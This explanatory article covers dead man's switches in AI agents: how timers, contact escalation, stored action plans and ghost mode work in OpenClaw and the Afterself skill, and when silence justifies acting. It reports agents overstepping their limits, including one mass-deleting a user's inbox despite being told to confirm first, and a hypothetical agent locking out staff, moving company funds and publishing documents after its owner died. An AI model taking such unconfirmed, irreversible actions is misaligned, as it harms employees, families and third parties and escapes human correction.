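# Dead man's switches in AI agents: acting on a person's instructions after their death

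## What a dead man's switch in an AI agent is

A dead man's switch is a mechanism that activates when a person fails to give an expected signal. Train drivers have used them for about a century. The driver holds a handle or pedal in place, and the train brakes if the driver lets go. In software, the signal is a login, a reply to an email or the press of a button, and if it doesn't arrive for a set number of days, the program does what its owner arranged beforehand. The owner of an AI agent can set up the same kind of switch, with an agent that sends messages, moves money, closes accounts and publishes files. If the owner has died by the time the switch activates, the agent carries out instructions that nobody can confirm, correct or withdraw.

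An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that can use tools such as email, a browser or a wallet for digital money without a person approving each step. The *principal* is the person the agent acts for, who in the case of a personal agent is its owner. A *check-in* is any signal from the principal that resets the timer. The *trigger* is the point at which the agent starts to carry out the stored instructions, and a *false trigger* is one that occurs while the principal is alive.

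OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, is a fair example of the software involved. It runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's inbox, calendar, files and chat apps. Few American laws or rulings mention such agents explicitly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), but the E-SIGN Act, a federal law of 2000 on electronic signatures, comes close. Baker McKenzie quotes its definition of an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action". That definition fits a dead man's switch fairly well.

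### Switches that stop and switches that act

A *stopping switch* is a dead man's switch that halts a system when the person stops responding. The Tangara trains that ran south from Sydney in 2003 had one. The driver held a foot pedal in a middle position or kept a twist-grip handle turned, and if the driver let go of both, the system cut the power and applied the emergency brakes.

An *acting switch* starts an action when the person goes silent. Hackaday, a site for hardware hobbyists, recounts that journalists and whistleblowers have occasionally used one. They set it to release damaging information if they stop checking in, which gives anyone considering abducting or killing them a reason not to.

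The two kinds of switch have different effects when the signal stops for a mundane reason, such as a flat battery. A stopping switch halts the train, which delays the passengers until the driver can set off again. An acting switch sends out the journalist's files even though the journalist is still alive, and a later check-in can't recall them. The usual terms are fail-safe and fail-deadly, though "fail-deadly" fits a bomb better than a switch that sends a farewell letter. According to a Priceonomics profile of an early commercial service, a personal switch could be either or neither, depending on what its user had asked for.

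Shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Unlike a kill switch, which a person has to press, a dead man's switch activates without anyone pressing it. That is its appeal when the only person who would have pressed it is dead.

A stopping switch can also fail by never firing. On 31 January 2003 a Tangara train overturned near Waterfall, south of Sydney, at about 117 km/h, and the driver and six passengers died. According to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*, the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal in its set position, so the brakes never came on. In a November 1988 memorandum quoted in the official investigation report, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, an instructor had warned the railway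 that the weight of his own legs alone would hold the pedal. The manufacturer answered in 1991 that a driver would have to weigh more than 115 kg to do this, and the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. Investigators also sampled 29 other cars and found wear marks in every one, consistent with people wedging a flagstick against the pedal to hold it in place.

The railway treated pressure on the pedal as evidence that the driver was conscious. A software check-in is just as indirect. A phone that logs in to an account automatically every morning will keep resetting the timer after its owner dies, and a principal who tires of the weekly prompt may write a script to answer it. Other trains in the state already had vigilance controls, which require a fresh response at intervals, warn with a light and then a sound, and brake if the driver still doesn't respond. A study for the Special Commission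 concluded that such a control would have prevented the accident. The NSW Ministry of Transport still declined to call it a complete substitute, because a train can reach a dangerous speed within one warning cycle.

Acting switches also give other people a stake in whether they fire. Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence documents in 2013, gave encrypted copies to various people and set up some automatic way to distribute the key if anything happened to him. The security specialist Bruce Schneier doubted the plan in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* (Schneier on Security, 2013). He wrote that in Snowden's place he would worry more about being killed to get the documents released than about being killed to prevent their release. Commenters replied that the United States would then have a motive to protect Snowden from everybody else. Which of them is right depends on who wants the files,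 and that has no effect on when a timer fires.

Forbidden Stories, an organisation that continues the work of threatened journalists, runs a system with the same defensive purpose, but people decide when to act. More than 250 reporters use its SafeBox Network to store their material, according to the organisation's *Exclusive Global Survey* (2026). Forbidden Stories steps in only if a reporter is imprisoned, abducted or murdered, not just because they have gone silent, and it brings in partner outlets only where an investigation is feasible and relevant.

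### What an AI agent adds to a timed email

The neuroscientist and writer David Eagleman founded Deathswitch, the service in the Priceonomics profile, in 2006. It emailed users on a schedule to ask for their password. After enough unanswered prompts, it sent the messages they had written to the addresses they had chosen. LastSignal, a newer open-source program that Hackaday describes, works similarly. By default, it writes to the user once a month, tries an emergency contact after several missed check-ins, and sends the stored messages if that person does not answer either.

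Programs like these store some text and a list of addresses. They can do harm, for example by sending a confession while the owner is still alive. But the owner can read beforehand exactly what the program will send and to whom.

An AI agent holds live credentials. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, wrote on X that a badly configured OpenClaw installation exposes every credential the agent uses, from passwords for other programs to the keys that sign transactions and messages. When the switch triggers, the agent can do anything those credentials allow. It can also use many tools in sequence, for example to look up a balance in a browser, make a transfer, email the accountant and delete the correspondence. An instruction to "settle my affairs" might become fifty such steps, none of which the person who gave it will have seen.

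An agent also has to interpret its instructions. A timed-email service cannot act on "Close the accounts I no longer need", but an agent will decide what it means using whatever files it finds at the time. The principal cannot check that interpretation in advance because the files will have changed. Even a plain instruction can go wrong. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, recounted telling OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watching it mass-delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction was short, recent and unambiguous, and the rest of the inbox survived because she was alive and close enough to intervene.

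A timed-email service is finished once it has sent its messages, but an agent may have no set end point. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design about a fictional technical standard from 2035, describes agents that run on a blockchain and continue after their owner has died or lost the seed phrase, the string of words that restores access to a wallet. In that story, the agent behaves as usual at first, then its behavior drifts, and there is no operator to hold accountable. An agent can also keep running after its owner's death without a blockchain if it is on a rented server and charges to the dead owner's card still go through.

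### The Alice scenario

*Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents* gives the fullest account of such a switch going wrong, though the story is hypothetical. The undated page is on the website of a campaign for the *API Liability Framework*, a proposal to make every automated action legally attributable to a specific human. The campaign wrote the story to support its case, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but an agent with ordinary business credentials could take every step in it.

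Alice is a founder who relies on an autonomous cloud agent to manage parts of her digital and financial infrastructure. Because she fears being locked out of her systems or coerced, she instructs the agent to transfer funds, revoke access credentials and publish encrypted data if she gives no sign of life for seven days. The agent needs no one else's approval to do this. Alice dies unexpectedly. Seven days later, the agent revokes her employees' access across the production systems, moves the company's funds into a frozen escrow account, and publishes internal documents that were never meant to be public.

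The revoked access first hurts the employees, who can no longer run the business, and then the customers, several of whom lose critical services. This damage is the easiest to repair, as long as someone still has an administrator account that the agent did not change.

The escrow transfer would harm many people, including staff waiting for wages, suppliers with unpaid invoices, and whoever inherits Alice's shares, though the campaign lists no victim for it. Somebody could eventually release the money, but a small company may fail before then.

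Publication can't be undone, and it harms anyone whose details or contracts are in the documents, though those people never agreed to Alice's arrangement. In the scenario, the documents are encrypted, yet confidential information gets out, so presumably the agent also releases the key. If it had published only the encrypted files, Alice would have left behind a threat that somebody could still have decided not to carry out.

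Alice's instructions make sense if someone is forcing her to hand over the company, because she might well want every login disabled and the money out of reach. They make no sense once she has died, because the agent then locks out the employees who would have kept the company going, which is the kind of lockout she set out to prevent.

Her fear was still reasonable. When Gerald Cotten, the founder of the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX, died in December 2018, about 115,000 clients could not retrieve $190 million because only he had known the password, according to the company's account in the Los Angeles Times' *$190 million is in limbo as Cryptocurrency exchange founder takes password* (2019). The case is weak evidence for the value of switches, though. A report released by the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia in June 2019 alleged that Cotten had moved customers' funds off the exchange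 to back his own trading, according to Forkast, and no switch would have recovered money that was already gone.

The campaign's main objection to Alice's switch is that nobody is accountable for it. She cannot be liable, the software provider disclaims responsibility, and no living person approved what it does. The campaign would require a living person to sign each such action. The law of agency supports this, since a principal's death ordinarily ends the agent's authority.

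### What silence can mean

The timer in the story registers seven days without a signal. Death is one of several possible explanations, and Alice's three instructions would have had a different effect under each.

| Why Alice is silent | Can she still decide? | What her instructions would do |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No | Lock out the people who could keep the company running |
| Incapacity, such as a coma | Not now, perhaps later | The same, and she may recover to find it done |
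| Detention or coercion | Yes, but she cannot speak freely | Possibly what she wanted |
| Lost access to the account or device that she checks in with | Yes | Damage that she can see coming and may be unable to stop |
| A holiday out of range | Yes | Damage that she discovers on her return |
| A broken phone | Yes | Damage while she sits at her desk |

Alice set the switch in case she lost access or was coerced, and her instructions suit coercion better. If she has only lost a password, they lock out her staff as well.

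Switches do sometimes go off while their users are alive. Sean Judge, who ran Deathswitch day to day, told Priceonomics that he heard "very, very rarely" from users whose switch had announced their death by mistake. He would check the database and find that all ten warning emails had gone out, and the user would then check the spam folder. "Rarely" was his impression, since he had no figures even for the number of clients.

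A user who stops replying may also just be asleep. In October 2026 an anonymous X user who had been ill for some days went to bed without telling the two OpenClaw agents on their laptop. By the user's account, which NDTV's *I Love You* (2026) relays without independent confirmation, the agents sent more than 60 messages over six hours, searched the laptop for a home address, and looked for ways to reach the emergency services. They could not place a call, but the user has since given them a way to do so, as The Tribune's *‘60 messages in 6 hours’* also reports. Neither report mentions a timer. The agents used the tools they had because the user did not reply.

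A Hackaday commenter tells a contrasting story, equally unverified. A friend who lived alone in the desert had a small device that alerted someone if he failed to reset a 48-hour timer. The alert came, the commenter flew out, and the friend was on a mountainside with his leg broken in several places. The switch could work without detecting why he was silent because it only sent someone to look, which was the right thing to do whether he was dead, hurt or forgetful.

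If the timer is right, though, and Alice is dead, the agent carries out her instruction when she can no longer change her mind. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another speculative design, describes software that goes on acting for "someone who can never again be consulted". While Alice was alive, a bad instruction posed little risk to her because she could cancel it if something changed, such as a new deputy, a lawsuit or an offer for the company. Her check-ins confirmed that she was alive, but not that she still wanted the documents published. She might have checked in two hundred times since she last read them.

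## Setting up the timer, the warnings and the stored instructions

A dead man's switch has to run without anyone prompting it. OpenClaw's scheduler stores jobs, wakes the agent when one is due, and can deliver the result to a chat, to another program or to nobody, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. The scheduler runs inside the Gateway, OpenClaw's background process, and jobs start only while the Gateway is running, according to *How automations work*, also from OpenClaw. If the Gateway runs on the owner's laptop and the laptop is off, no checks take place, but the time since the owner's last check-in keeps increasing.

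### How an agent starts work without a prompt

A job set for an exact time, such as 16:00 on 1 February 2027, runs once. It runs whether or not the owner is alive, so by itself it is only a delayed message. The owner can turn it into a dead man's switch by having every check-in move the date forward. But if a check-in fails to move the date, the job runs while the owner is alive and believes everything is in order.

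A recurring job runs at a fixed interval or by a calendar rule, which suits a weekly email asking the owner to reply. Calendar rules are easy to get wrong. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* gives the example of a rule meant as "9 a.m. on the 15th, but only if it's a Monday". The job runs on every 15th and every Monday, so five or six times a month.

A *scheduled check* wakes the agent at a set interval to see whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw creates one called "Proactive check" during first setup. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the check runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval. OpenClaw used to call this a heartbeat and kept its instructions in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. It has retired heartbeats and no longer reads that file at runtime, so switches that still depend on the file may not work.

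A recurring check suits a dead man's switch better than a single job set for an exact time because it can trigger different actions on different days. Each check compares the current time with the time of the last check-in, so the agent can send a reminder on the third day and ask a friend on the fourth.

But running the model for every check is wasteful. A check every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day, and under the old heartbeat each one could send the model about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) of past conversation, by OpenClaw's estimate. The owner can instead have OpenClaw run a short script before a job and start the model only if the script finds that a condition is met. For a dead man's switch, the script would calculate how long ago the owner last checked in, and on most days it would do nothing more.

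If the owner tests such a job with the ordinary run command, OpenClaw skips the script and carries out the job's instructions at once, even if the condition does not hold. Testing a job that sends farewell letters would send them. With the `--due` option, the command carries out the instructions only if the condition holds.

Two other OpenClaw defaults could cause problems for a switch that may have to wait for years. After downtime, the scheduler catches up on recurring jobs that it missed, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. The first check after a week with the computer off will therefore find a week of silence, even if the owner was at home. OpenClaw also disables every job attached to a chat when the owner archives it, and does not enable them again if the owner restores it, so an owner could turn off the switch without noticing while tidying their chat list.

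### Afterself, from armed to triggered

Afterself is a published skill for OpenClaw, meaning a set of plain-language instructions and scripts for the agent to use. With it, the agent watches for the owner's absence, carries out their stored wishes and, if the owner wants, keeps answering messages in their voice. The skills.sh directory showed one install a week, so hardly anyone appears to use it. It is still a useful example because its instructions are public and cover the whole sequence from timer to trigger.

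During setup, the agent asks the owner which chat apps to use, how often to check in, whom to contact and what should happen afterwards. It stores the instructions for what should happen afterwards as action plans in an encrypted vault. The agent must open the vault after the owner dies, so the owner has to leave the password where the agent can read it. The encryption protects the plans from someone who copies the file, but not from someone who controls the agent.

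Once the owner has *armed* the switch, it measures the time since their last message. Any message to the agent, on any subject, counts as a check-in. After 72 hours without one, the switch is *overdue*, and the agent sends a *ping* such as "Hey, just checking in" on every channel the owner chose. If the owner does not reply, the switch enters the *warning* state. This is a *grace period*, the time between a missed check-in and the next step towards the trigger, and it lasts 24 hours by default.

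When the grace period ends, the switch moves to *escalating*, and the agent asks other people whether the principal is alive. Depending on their answers, the agent either resets the timer or moves the switch to *triggered* and starts on the action plans.

Ben, an invented owner, keeps the default settings. He writes to his agent at 09:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 and then goes silent. His scheduled check runs at 15 and 45 minutes past each hour.

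| When | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 October, 09:00 | Armed | Ben's message resets the timer |
| Thursday 8 October, 09:15 | Overdue | The agent finds that 72 hours have passed and sends a ping |
| Thursday 8 October, 09:45 | Warning | The agent finds no reply and starts the 24-hour grace period |
| Friday 9 October, by 10:15 | Escalating | The agent writes to Ben's trusted contacts |
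| Later on Friday, at the earliest | Triggered | A majority of the contacts report that Ben is absent |
| When the escalation timeout runs out | Triggered | Nobody has confirmed that Ben is alive |

The half hour between the ping and the warning is an assumption, because Afterself sets no length for it, but it makes little difference. The missing figure in the last row matters far more. The instructions mention a setting called `escalationTimeout` but give no default, and the agent never asks about it during setup, so Ben can't tell whether his contacts have an hour to answer or a week. The skill's `config get` command prints the stored settings, so he should look for the value there and choose his own before he arms the switch.

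The instructions are also unclear about what happens if Ben replies late. In the state diagram, an arrow marked "any owner reply resets to armed" appears to lead back from escalation too. The written rule counts the owner's message as a check-in while the switch is armed or in the warning state, but doesn't mention escalation. If Ben finds his phone on Friday afternoon and writes "I'm here, stop", a sensible agent would stand down, but no written rule requires it to. The instructions also have no rule for an owner who writes after the trigger.

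### What the contacts' answers decide

While the switch is escalating, a script counts the contacts' answers and returns one of three decisions. If any contact has confirmed that the owner is alive, the agent stands down and resets the timer. If a majority have confirmed that the owner is absent, the agent triggers the switch; otherwise, it waits.

A majority may be very few people. If Ben names only one contact, one worried reply is enough to set off the trigger. If he names three, two can set it off on Friday morning while the third is with Ben and hasn't yet looked at her phone.

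When the timeout runs out, the agent applies a second set of rules. It stands down if anyone has said that the owner is alive, and it triggers if someone has reported the owner absent and nobody has contradicted them. Afterself also triggers if no contact has replied. In that case, the agent logs that extra caution is needed, but it doesn't wait longer or skip any actions.

One argument for this rule is that contacts change their numbers, ignore messages from unfamiliar software, or die before the owner does. If the switch needed an answer from one of them, a single unreachable friend could block it permanently, and someone who set up a switch because they have few close friends would get nothing from it.

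But escalation is meant to give the agent information that the timer can't, and it gives none when nobody replies. A single fault can also cause all of the silence. If the agent has lost its connection to WhatsApp, Ben never sees the ping, his ordinary messages don't reach the agent, and his contacts don't get the question. The agent would then trigger because its own connection was broken. LastSignal also sends its messages if the emergency contact doesn't answer, but a false trigger there delivers some letters early, while one in Afterself could also close accounts and post to social media.

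When contacts reply, the agent looks for keywords. Those for "alive" include *alive*, *fine*, *ok*, *here*, *talked* and *yes*, and those for "absent" include *no*, *haven't*, *worried*, *gone*, *missing* and *confirm*. Many natural replies contain words from both lists.

| Reply about Ben | "Alive" words | "Absent" words | What the contact means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I haven't talked to him since Sunday." | talked | no, haven't | Out of touch |
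| "He's fine, no need to be worried, he's gone to his sister's." | fine | no, worried, gone | Alive |
| "Yes, I can confirm that he died on Thursday." | yes | confirm | Dead |

The instructions list the rule for "alive" first, then the rule for "absent", then a rule to ask again if the reply is ambiguous, but they don't define "ambiguous". If the agent stops at the first match, it records all three replies as proof that Ben is alive. Any one of them would reset the timer, so the friend who reports Ben's death would cancel his last wishes. If the agent goes by whichever rule has more matches, it gets the first reply right, records Ben as absent on the second although he is alive, and finds a tie on the third.

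The agent also mishandles shorter replies. Neither list includes *died* or *dead*, so it would not recognize "He died on Thursday". It would then ask Ben's sister whether she has been in contact with him recently, and tell her to reply YES if he's okay. "Is he ok?" contains only an "alive" word, so a contact who knows nothing would reset the timer by asking.

A current language model would almost certainly understand every one of these replies. But its instructions include the lists, and the script receives only the model's verdict. What happens to Ben's switch therefore depends on whether the model follows the lists or its own understanding of the message, and Ben can't know in advance which it will follow.

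### What the stored instructions can do

An action plan in Afterself can contain six types of action:

- a chat message, with attachments if the owner wants them
- an email
- the closing of an account, by working through the website in a browser or by emailing the company's support address
- a post on Twitter, Instagram, Facebook or LinkedIn
- a transfer of cryptocurrency
- a custom action, which sends data to any web address that the owner has specified

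Each action has a delay, such as zero, 24 hours or seven days. After the trigger, the agent merges the actions from all the plans into one list and sorts it by delay. An owner who wrote the plans separately may not expect this. Suppose Ben's family plan sends his sister a letter after 24 hours, so that somebody has time to phone her first, and his public plan posts a farewell on Facebook with no delay. The post will go out a day before the letter, and his sister could learn of his death from Facebook before anyone phones her.

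If an action fails, the agent tries again after two, four and six seconds, up to a limit the owner can set. That helps with a dropped connection but not with a website that is down for an hour. If the action worked and only the confirmation got lost, retrying can send the same letter twice. According to OpenClaw, its own scheduler doesn't automatically resend a message when it can't determine whether the first one arrived, and instead records the result as unknown.

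For the cryptocurrency action, the agent notifies an escrow service if the owner has set one up. Otherwise it only writes the details of the transfer in a log, so if Ben leaves his coins to his daughter, a living person still has to send them by hand.

No instruction has the agent ask Ben to reread his plans. He can change or delete them at any time, but his check-ins only reset the timer. A reminder would be easy to add. The skill already lets the agent mention at check-in, at most once a week, that Ben holds no tokens if he has joined its token pool.

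### The token pool and the voice that goes on replying

Afterself describes its optional pool as a tontine, an old arrangement in which the members who live longest share what the dead members leave behind. Each member holds tokens on the Solana blockchain. When a member's switch triggers, the agent moves all of that member's tokens to the pool to be redistributed to "everyone still around".

The agent makes the transfer before it carries out any of the owner's wishes. If the transfer fails, the agent tries three more times and then moves on to the action plans. A member can't stay in the pool and opt out of the transfer. The pool gets Ben's tokens within minutes of the trigger, while his daughter has to wait for somebody to read the log. If the trigger was false, the agent gives away Ben's tokens before it sends any letter that might lead someone to phone him.

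How the survivors would get their money is less clear. The skill's commands can send tokens to the pool and display its balance, but none pays anyone. Payment presumably depends on whoever controls the pool's wallet. Gen Agent Trust Hub's security audit, *afterself* (2026), reports that the wallet's address is fixed in the code. The pool also seems to conflict with the skill's ethical principles, which forbid any action that benefits the agent or a third party.

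The pool also gives other members a reason to want the switch to trigger. A trusted contact who holds tokens gains a little by reporting Ben absent or by not replying. An owner can avoid this conflict of interest by leaving the pool off or by choosing contacts who aren't in it.

The other option is ghost mode, in which the agent goes on answering messages sent to the owner after the action plans are complete. While the owner is alive, the agent analyses the messages they have written to learn their usual tone, message length and use of emoji. After the trigger, it looks up similar past messages and answers as the owner would have. Over time it replies to fewer messages, and eventually to none.

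The rules for ghost mode forbid the agent from claiming to be alive or human, inventing opinions the owner never expressed, making commitments or carrying out financial transactions. If someone asks directly, it must say that it is an AI.

A label on the messages, however, is optional. If the owner turns it on, the agent opens each conversation with a candle emoji and explains what it is. Without the label, a friend who hasn't heard that Ben died may chat with the agent for some time before thinking to ask whether it is a machine. When someone raises a subject that the owner has blocked, the agent gives a set answer, "It's not something I ever really discussed." If Ben blocked his divorce because he had discussed it a great deal, that answer would be a lie in his name to someone who knows it is false.

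Ghost mode stops if someone on a list of chosen contacts writes "stop", "deactivate" or "shut down". Only these contacts can end it this way, so an owner who turns it on should list at least their closest relatives, who never agreed to it and are likely to have the strongest feelings about it.

### Two narrower designs

LastSignal only delivers messages. The owner runs it on their own server, as Linuxiac's *LastSignal Is a New Open-Source Dead Man’s Switch You Can Self-Host* reports.

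Its encryption works differently from that of Afterself's vault. Each recipient has a public key and a private key. The owner's browser encrypts a message with the recipient's public key before sending it, and only the private key can decrypt it. A passphrase that only the recipient knows protects the private key. The server stores the messages in encrypted form, so someone who steals it can't read them.

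Recipients need their keys before the owner can write to them, so they will know that a message is waiting. They could also easily forget a passphrase that they haven't used in ten years, and there is no master key if they do. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a letter to a spouse, who can practise using the passphrase, but LastSignal is the wrong tool for a confession to someone who must not suspect anything.

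Google's Inactive Account Manager covers only a Google account. The owner chooses from a short list how many months the account must be inactive before Google acts, and Google warns them before that period ends. If the period ends, Google can notify people the owner named, share selected data such as photos or email with them, and delete the account if the owner asked for that. Google can change the periods and options, so anyone who relies on them should recheck the settings page occasionally.

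A wait of months makes it useless for anything urgent, such as telling Ben's customers that he has died, but a few weeks in hospital will not set it off. The menu is short enough for the owner to read every possible outcome in a minute or two. Afterself allows far more, but Ben can't know beforehand exactly what his agent will do on a website when it tries to close his account.

### Fixed code and the model's judgement

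Fixed code in the scheduler determines when the agent wakes. Afterself's scripts then store the state of the switch, compare times, count the contacts' answers, encrypt the plans and move the tokens. The model does almost everything else. It sends the pings, interprets the replies, checks whether escalation has run past its timeout, waits out the delays, retries failed actions and navigates the websites where it closes accounts. The scripts run only when the model calls them, and the skill's instructions to the model state that "you make the decisions".

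Fixed code does the same thing every time, which matters for a program that may run once, years from now, when its owner can't correct it. The owner can test it by changing the date. Its behaviour won't change if a provider replaces the model, and a contact can't persuade it to act differently. Checking whether 72 hours have passed requires no judgement, so a model would add nothing.

The model is better than a script at handling things its owner didn't foresee. It can recognise that "He died on Thursday" reports a death, and it can find the button for closing an account after the company redesigns the page. A script written in 2026 would probably fail to find that button in 2030. That might be the better outcome, though, because nobody will be watching if the model presses the wrong button.

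An owner who uses OpenClaw doesn't have to accept Afterself's division. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, a job can run a fixed command or a script instead of a model turn. A command or script can handle the timer, the reminders and any letter the owner has already finished. The script should report its errors to the owner, because a check that fails silently looks the same as one that found nothing to do.

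For the contacts, two links would work better than a list of keywords, one for "I have heard from him" and one for "I haven't". If the owner prefers to let people answer in their own words, the model's interpretation of a reply could be allowed to stop the switch but never to trigger it. A bereaved sister who has already told the agent that her brother is dead would then still have to press a link, which is unkind but much less harmful than a false trigger.

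Closing accounts through a browser is the hardest of these tasks to do with fixed code, because each website is different and most will have changed by the time the agent visits them. An owner who wants this done has to rely on the model's judgement or leave a list of the accounts to a living person.

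## Deciding when silence counts as death

A timer measures how long the owner has been silent, and the agent can only guess from that whether the owner is dead. If the timer is short, most of its alarms will be false, because few owners die in any given week while plenty lose a phone or go hiking. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem. Even a good test flags mostly healthy people, because there are so many more of them.

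### How often a silent owner is dead

In this illustrative example, only the risk of death comes from data. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates for 2023, gives a man of 29 a 0.197% chance of dying within a year, about the same as a woman of 43. Ben is 29, so his risk is about 0.2%. He sets his timer to seven days, and while he is alive he goes silent for that long once every two years.

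Among 10,000 owners like him, about 20 would die in a year, and each death would lead to a seven-day silence. The living owners would produce about 5,000 such silences. Only 20 of the 5,020 silences, or 0.4%, would come from a death, so an agent that relied on the timer alone would be wrong 250 times for every time it was right.

Suppose the agent also asks Ben's contacts, who fail to confirm that he is alive in 99% of deaths and 5% of false alarms. In the other 1% of deaths, a contact might mistake an old message for a new one. Failing to confirm includes not answering, which Afterself also treats as grounds to trigger. That leaves 19.8 of the 20 deaths and 250 of the 5,000 false alarms, so the chance that Ben is dead rises to about 7%.

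Unconfirmed silence is about 20 times as likely after a death as in a false alarm (99 / 5 = 19.8). Doctors call this figure a likelihood ratio. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains that doctors multiply their starting odds by it. Good contacts therefore improve any timer, but if the odds start at 250 to 1 against death, death is still unlikely after unconfirmed silence, at about 13 to 1 against.

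A longer timer raises the starting odds that silence means death. If Ben waits 60 days, and a living owner is silent for that long only once a century, the 10,000 owners produce 100 false alarms a year instead of 5,000.

| Timer | Contacts asked | Deaths let through per year | False alarms let through per year | Chance that the owner is dead | Chance of a false trigger in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
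| 7 days | No | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 99% |
| 7 days | Yes | 19.8 | 250 | 7% | 22% |
| 60 days | No | 20 | 100 | 17% | 10% |
| 60 days | Yes | 19.8 | 5 | 80% | 0.5% |

The last column is for one owner who lives through all ten years and rearms the switch after each false trigger. If false triggers come at random and Ben can expect *n* of them in that time, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*). With a seven-day timer and no contacts, *n* is 5. Adding contacts lowers *n* to 0.25, and also lengthening the timer to 60 days lowers it to 0.005.

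The same life table gives Ben about a 2.4% chance of dying between 29 and 39. With a seven-day timer and contacts, he is roughly nine times as likely to have a false trigger as to die.

The result depends heavily on age. A man of 75 has a 3.4% chance of dying within the year. If he had Ben's habits, a seven-day silence that his contacts could not explain would mean death 57% of the time, against 7% for Ben. If someone arms a switch at 29 and never adjusts it, it will be a much better test of death when he is 75, although by then he may also spend more weeks in hospital.

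### How far to trust these numbers

The example's weakest assumption is that a living owner goes silent for 60 days only once a century. People change software more often than that, and an owner who moves to another agent and forgets the old one will be permanently silent. If living owners went silent once in ten years, only 2% of 60-day silences would mean the owner had died, or 28% if the contacts also failed to confirm that the owner was alive.

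Waiting also rules out some causes of silence faster than others. A broken phone rarely keeps someone silent for a month. According to Missing People's *Key information*, 6% of adults reported missing in the UK stay missing for more than a week and 3% for more than a month, so half of those still missing after a week are still missing after a month. Some of them have presumably died, but the figures suggest that people who are really out of reach tend to remain so.

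Police records give a rough check on how often silence means death. From April 2024 to March 2025, Police Scotland opened 14,670 missing-person investigations, and 97 people died, or about 0.7%, according to the Scottish Government's *National Missing Persons Framework for Scotland 2025* (2025). Children account for 62% of the investigations, so the rate for adults is probably higher, but it would be only 1.7% even if all 97 were adults.

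These investigations began because somebody was worried enough to call the police, which is stronger evidence than an expired timer. But 94% of the missing people were found or came back within 48 hours, before a seven-day timer would have run out, so the 0.7% can't be used in place of Ben's 0.4%. Still, the 0.7% figure makes it more plausible that an alarm about a missing person is usually false.

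### How sure the agent must be before it acts

Whether 80% is good enough depends on what the agent will do. Let *p* be the probability that the owner is dead. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if the owner is dead, and *C* the harm of acting if the owner is alive, both measured against doing nothing. The expected benefit is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*, so acting is worthwhile when

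*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Doctors have had this rule for about fifty years. Pauker and Kassirer worked it out for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Nixon and colleagues write Pauker and Kassirer's threshold as 1/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the harm from wrongly holding back divided by the harm from wrongly acting. Here *r* is *B*/*C*, so the formula is the same as the one above. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, also a medical paper, gives the threshold as the loss divided by the loss plus the benefit.

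Few people can put a number on the harm of sending a farewell letter while its writer is still alive, so Nixon and colleagues start with *p*, the probability that the person has died. They calculate (1 − *p*)/*p* and ask whether wrongly holding back would be at least that many times as bad as wrongly acting.

Their example is a woman whose urine test shows bacteria but who has no symptoms. She has about a 6% chance of developing an infection with symptoms, so treating her now is justified only if leaving such an infection untreated is at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is, so they would wait.

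For Ben's four settings, the benefit would have to be at least 250, 13, 5 and one quarter times the harm, in the order of the table.

If Ben is dead, his sister will probably keep his farewell letter for the rest of her life, but if he is alive, she will have a terrible hour until he picks up the phone. If he judges the benefit to be 20 times the harm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and a seven-day timer with contacts just meets it. If the letter also confesses an affair, a phone call won't undo the harm. With a benefit only three times the harm, the threshold rises to 25%, and of the four settings only the 60-day timer with contacts meets it.

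Publishing company files is much harder to justify. If the harm to a living owner's business would be 20 times the benefit of publishing after the owner's death, the probability that the owner is dead must be at least 20/21, or about 95%. None of the four settings reaches that threshold.

In the Alice scenario, publication hurt people outside the company and apparently helped no one, even though Alice really was dead. *B* was therefore zero or negative, so no probability of death was high enough to justify acting, and a better timer would not have improved her instruction.

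The formula compares acting now with never acting, which makes a short timer look better than it is, because Ben's agent could also act later. His sister will value the letter nearly as much in December as in October, so sending it on day seven gains very little over sending it on day 60. *B* should include only the benefit that would be lost by waiting. That is small for the letter but large for a note about who should feed the dog, which is worth a lot on the first day and nothing by the end of the week.

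### What a long timer costs

A 60-day timer leaves Ben's agent running as usual for two months after his death, so his sister might receive an automatic birthday greeting from him two weeks after the funeral. The website *A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents* describes a proposal called WAKE for what agents should do when their owners die. Without such a plan, according to the website, automated payments continue, scheduled messages still go out, and the family can't get at what they need.

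The delay also disrupts anything tied to a date. His funeral wishes arrive after the funeral, and if he was the only person who could run the payroll, his staff miss two pay days.

The switch may not last 60 days either. Once the bank learns that Ben has died, it may block his card. If that card pays for the server or the model, the agent will stop. A longer timer therefore reduces false triggers but increases the chance that a real death triggers nothing.

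People usually learn of a death well before a 60-day timer runs out, so the agent doesn't have to rely on the timer alone. Under WAKE, long inactivity only triggers attempts to reach the owner and their emergency contacts, and a person the owner has designated must confirm the death before the agent carries out the plan. If the agent also accepts a report from that person at any time, the timer becomes a backup, and its length adds little delay in most cases.

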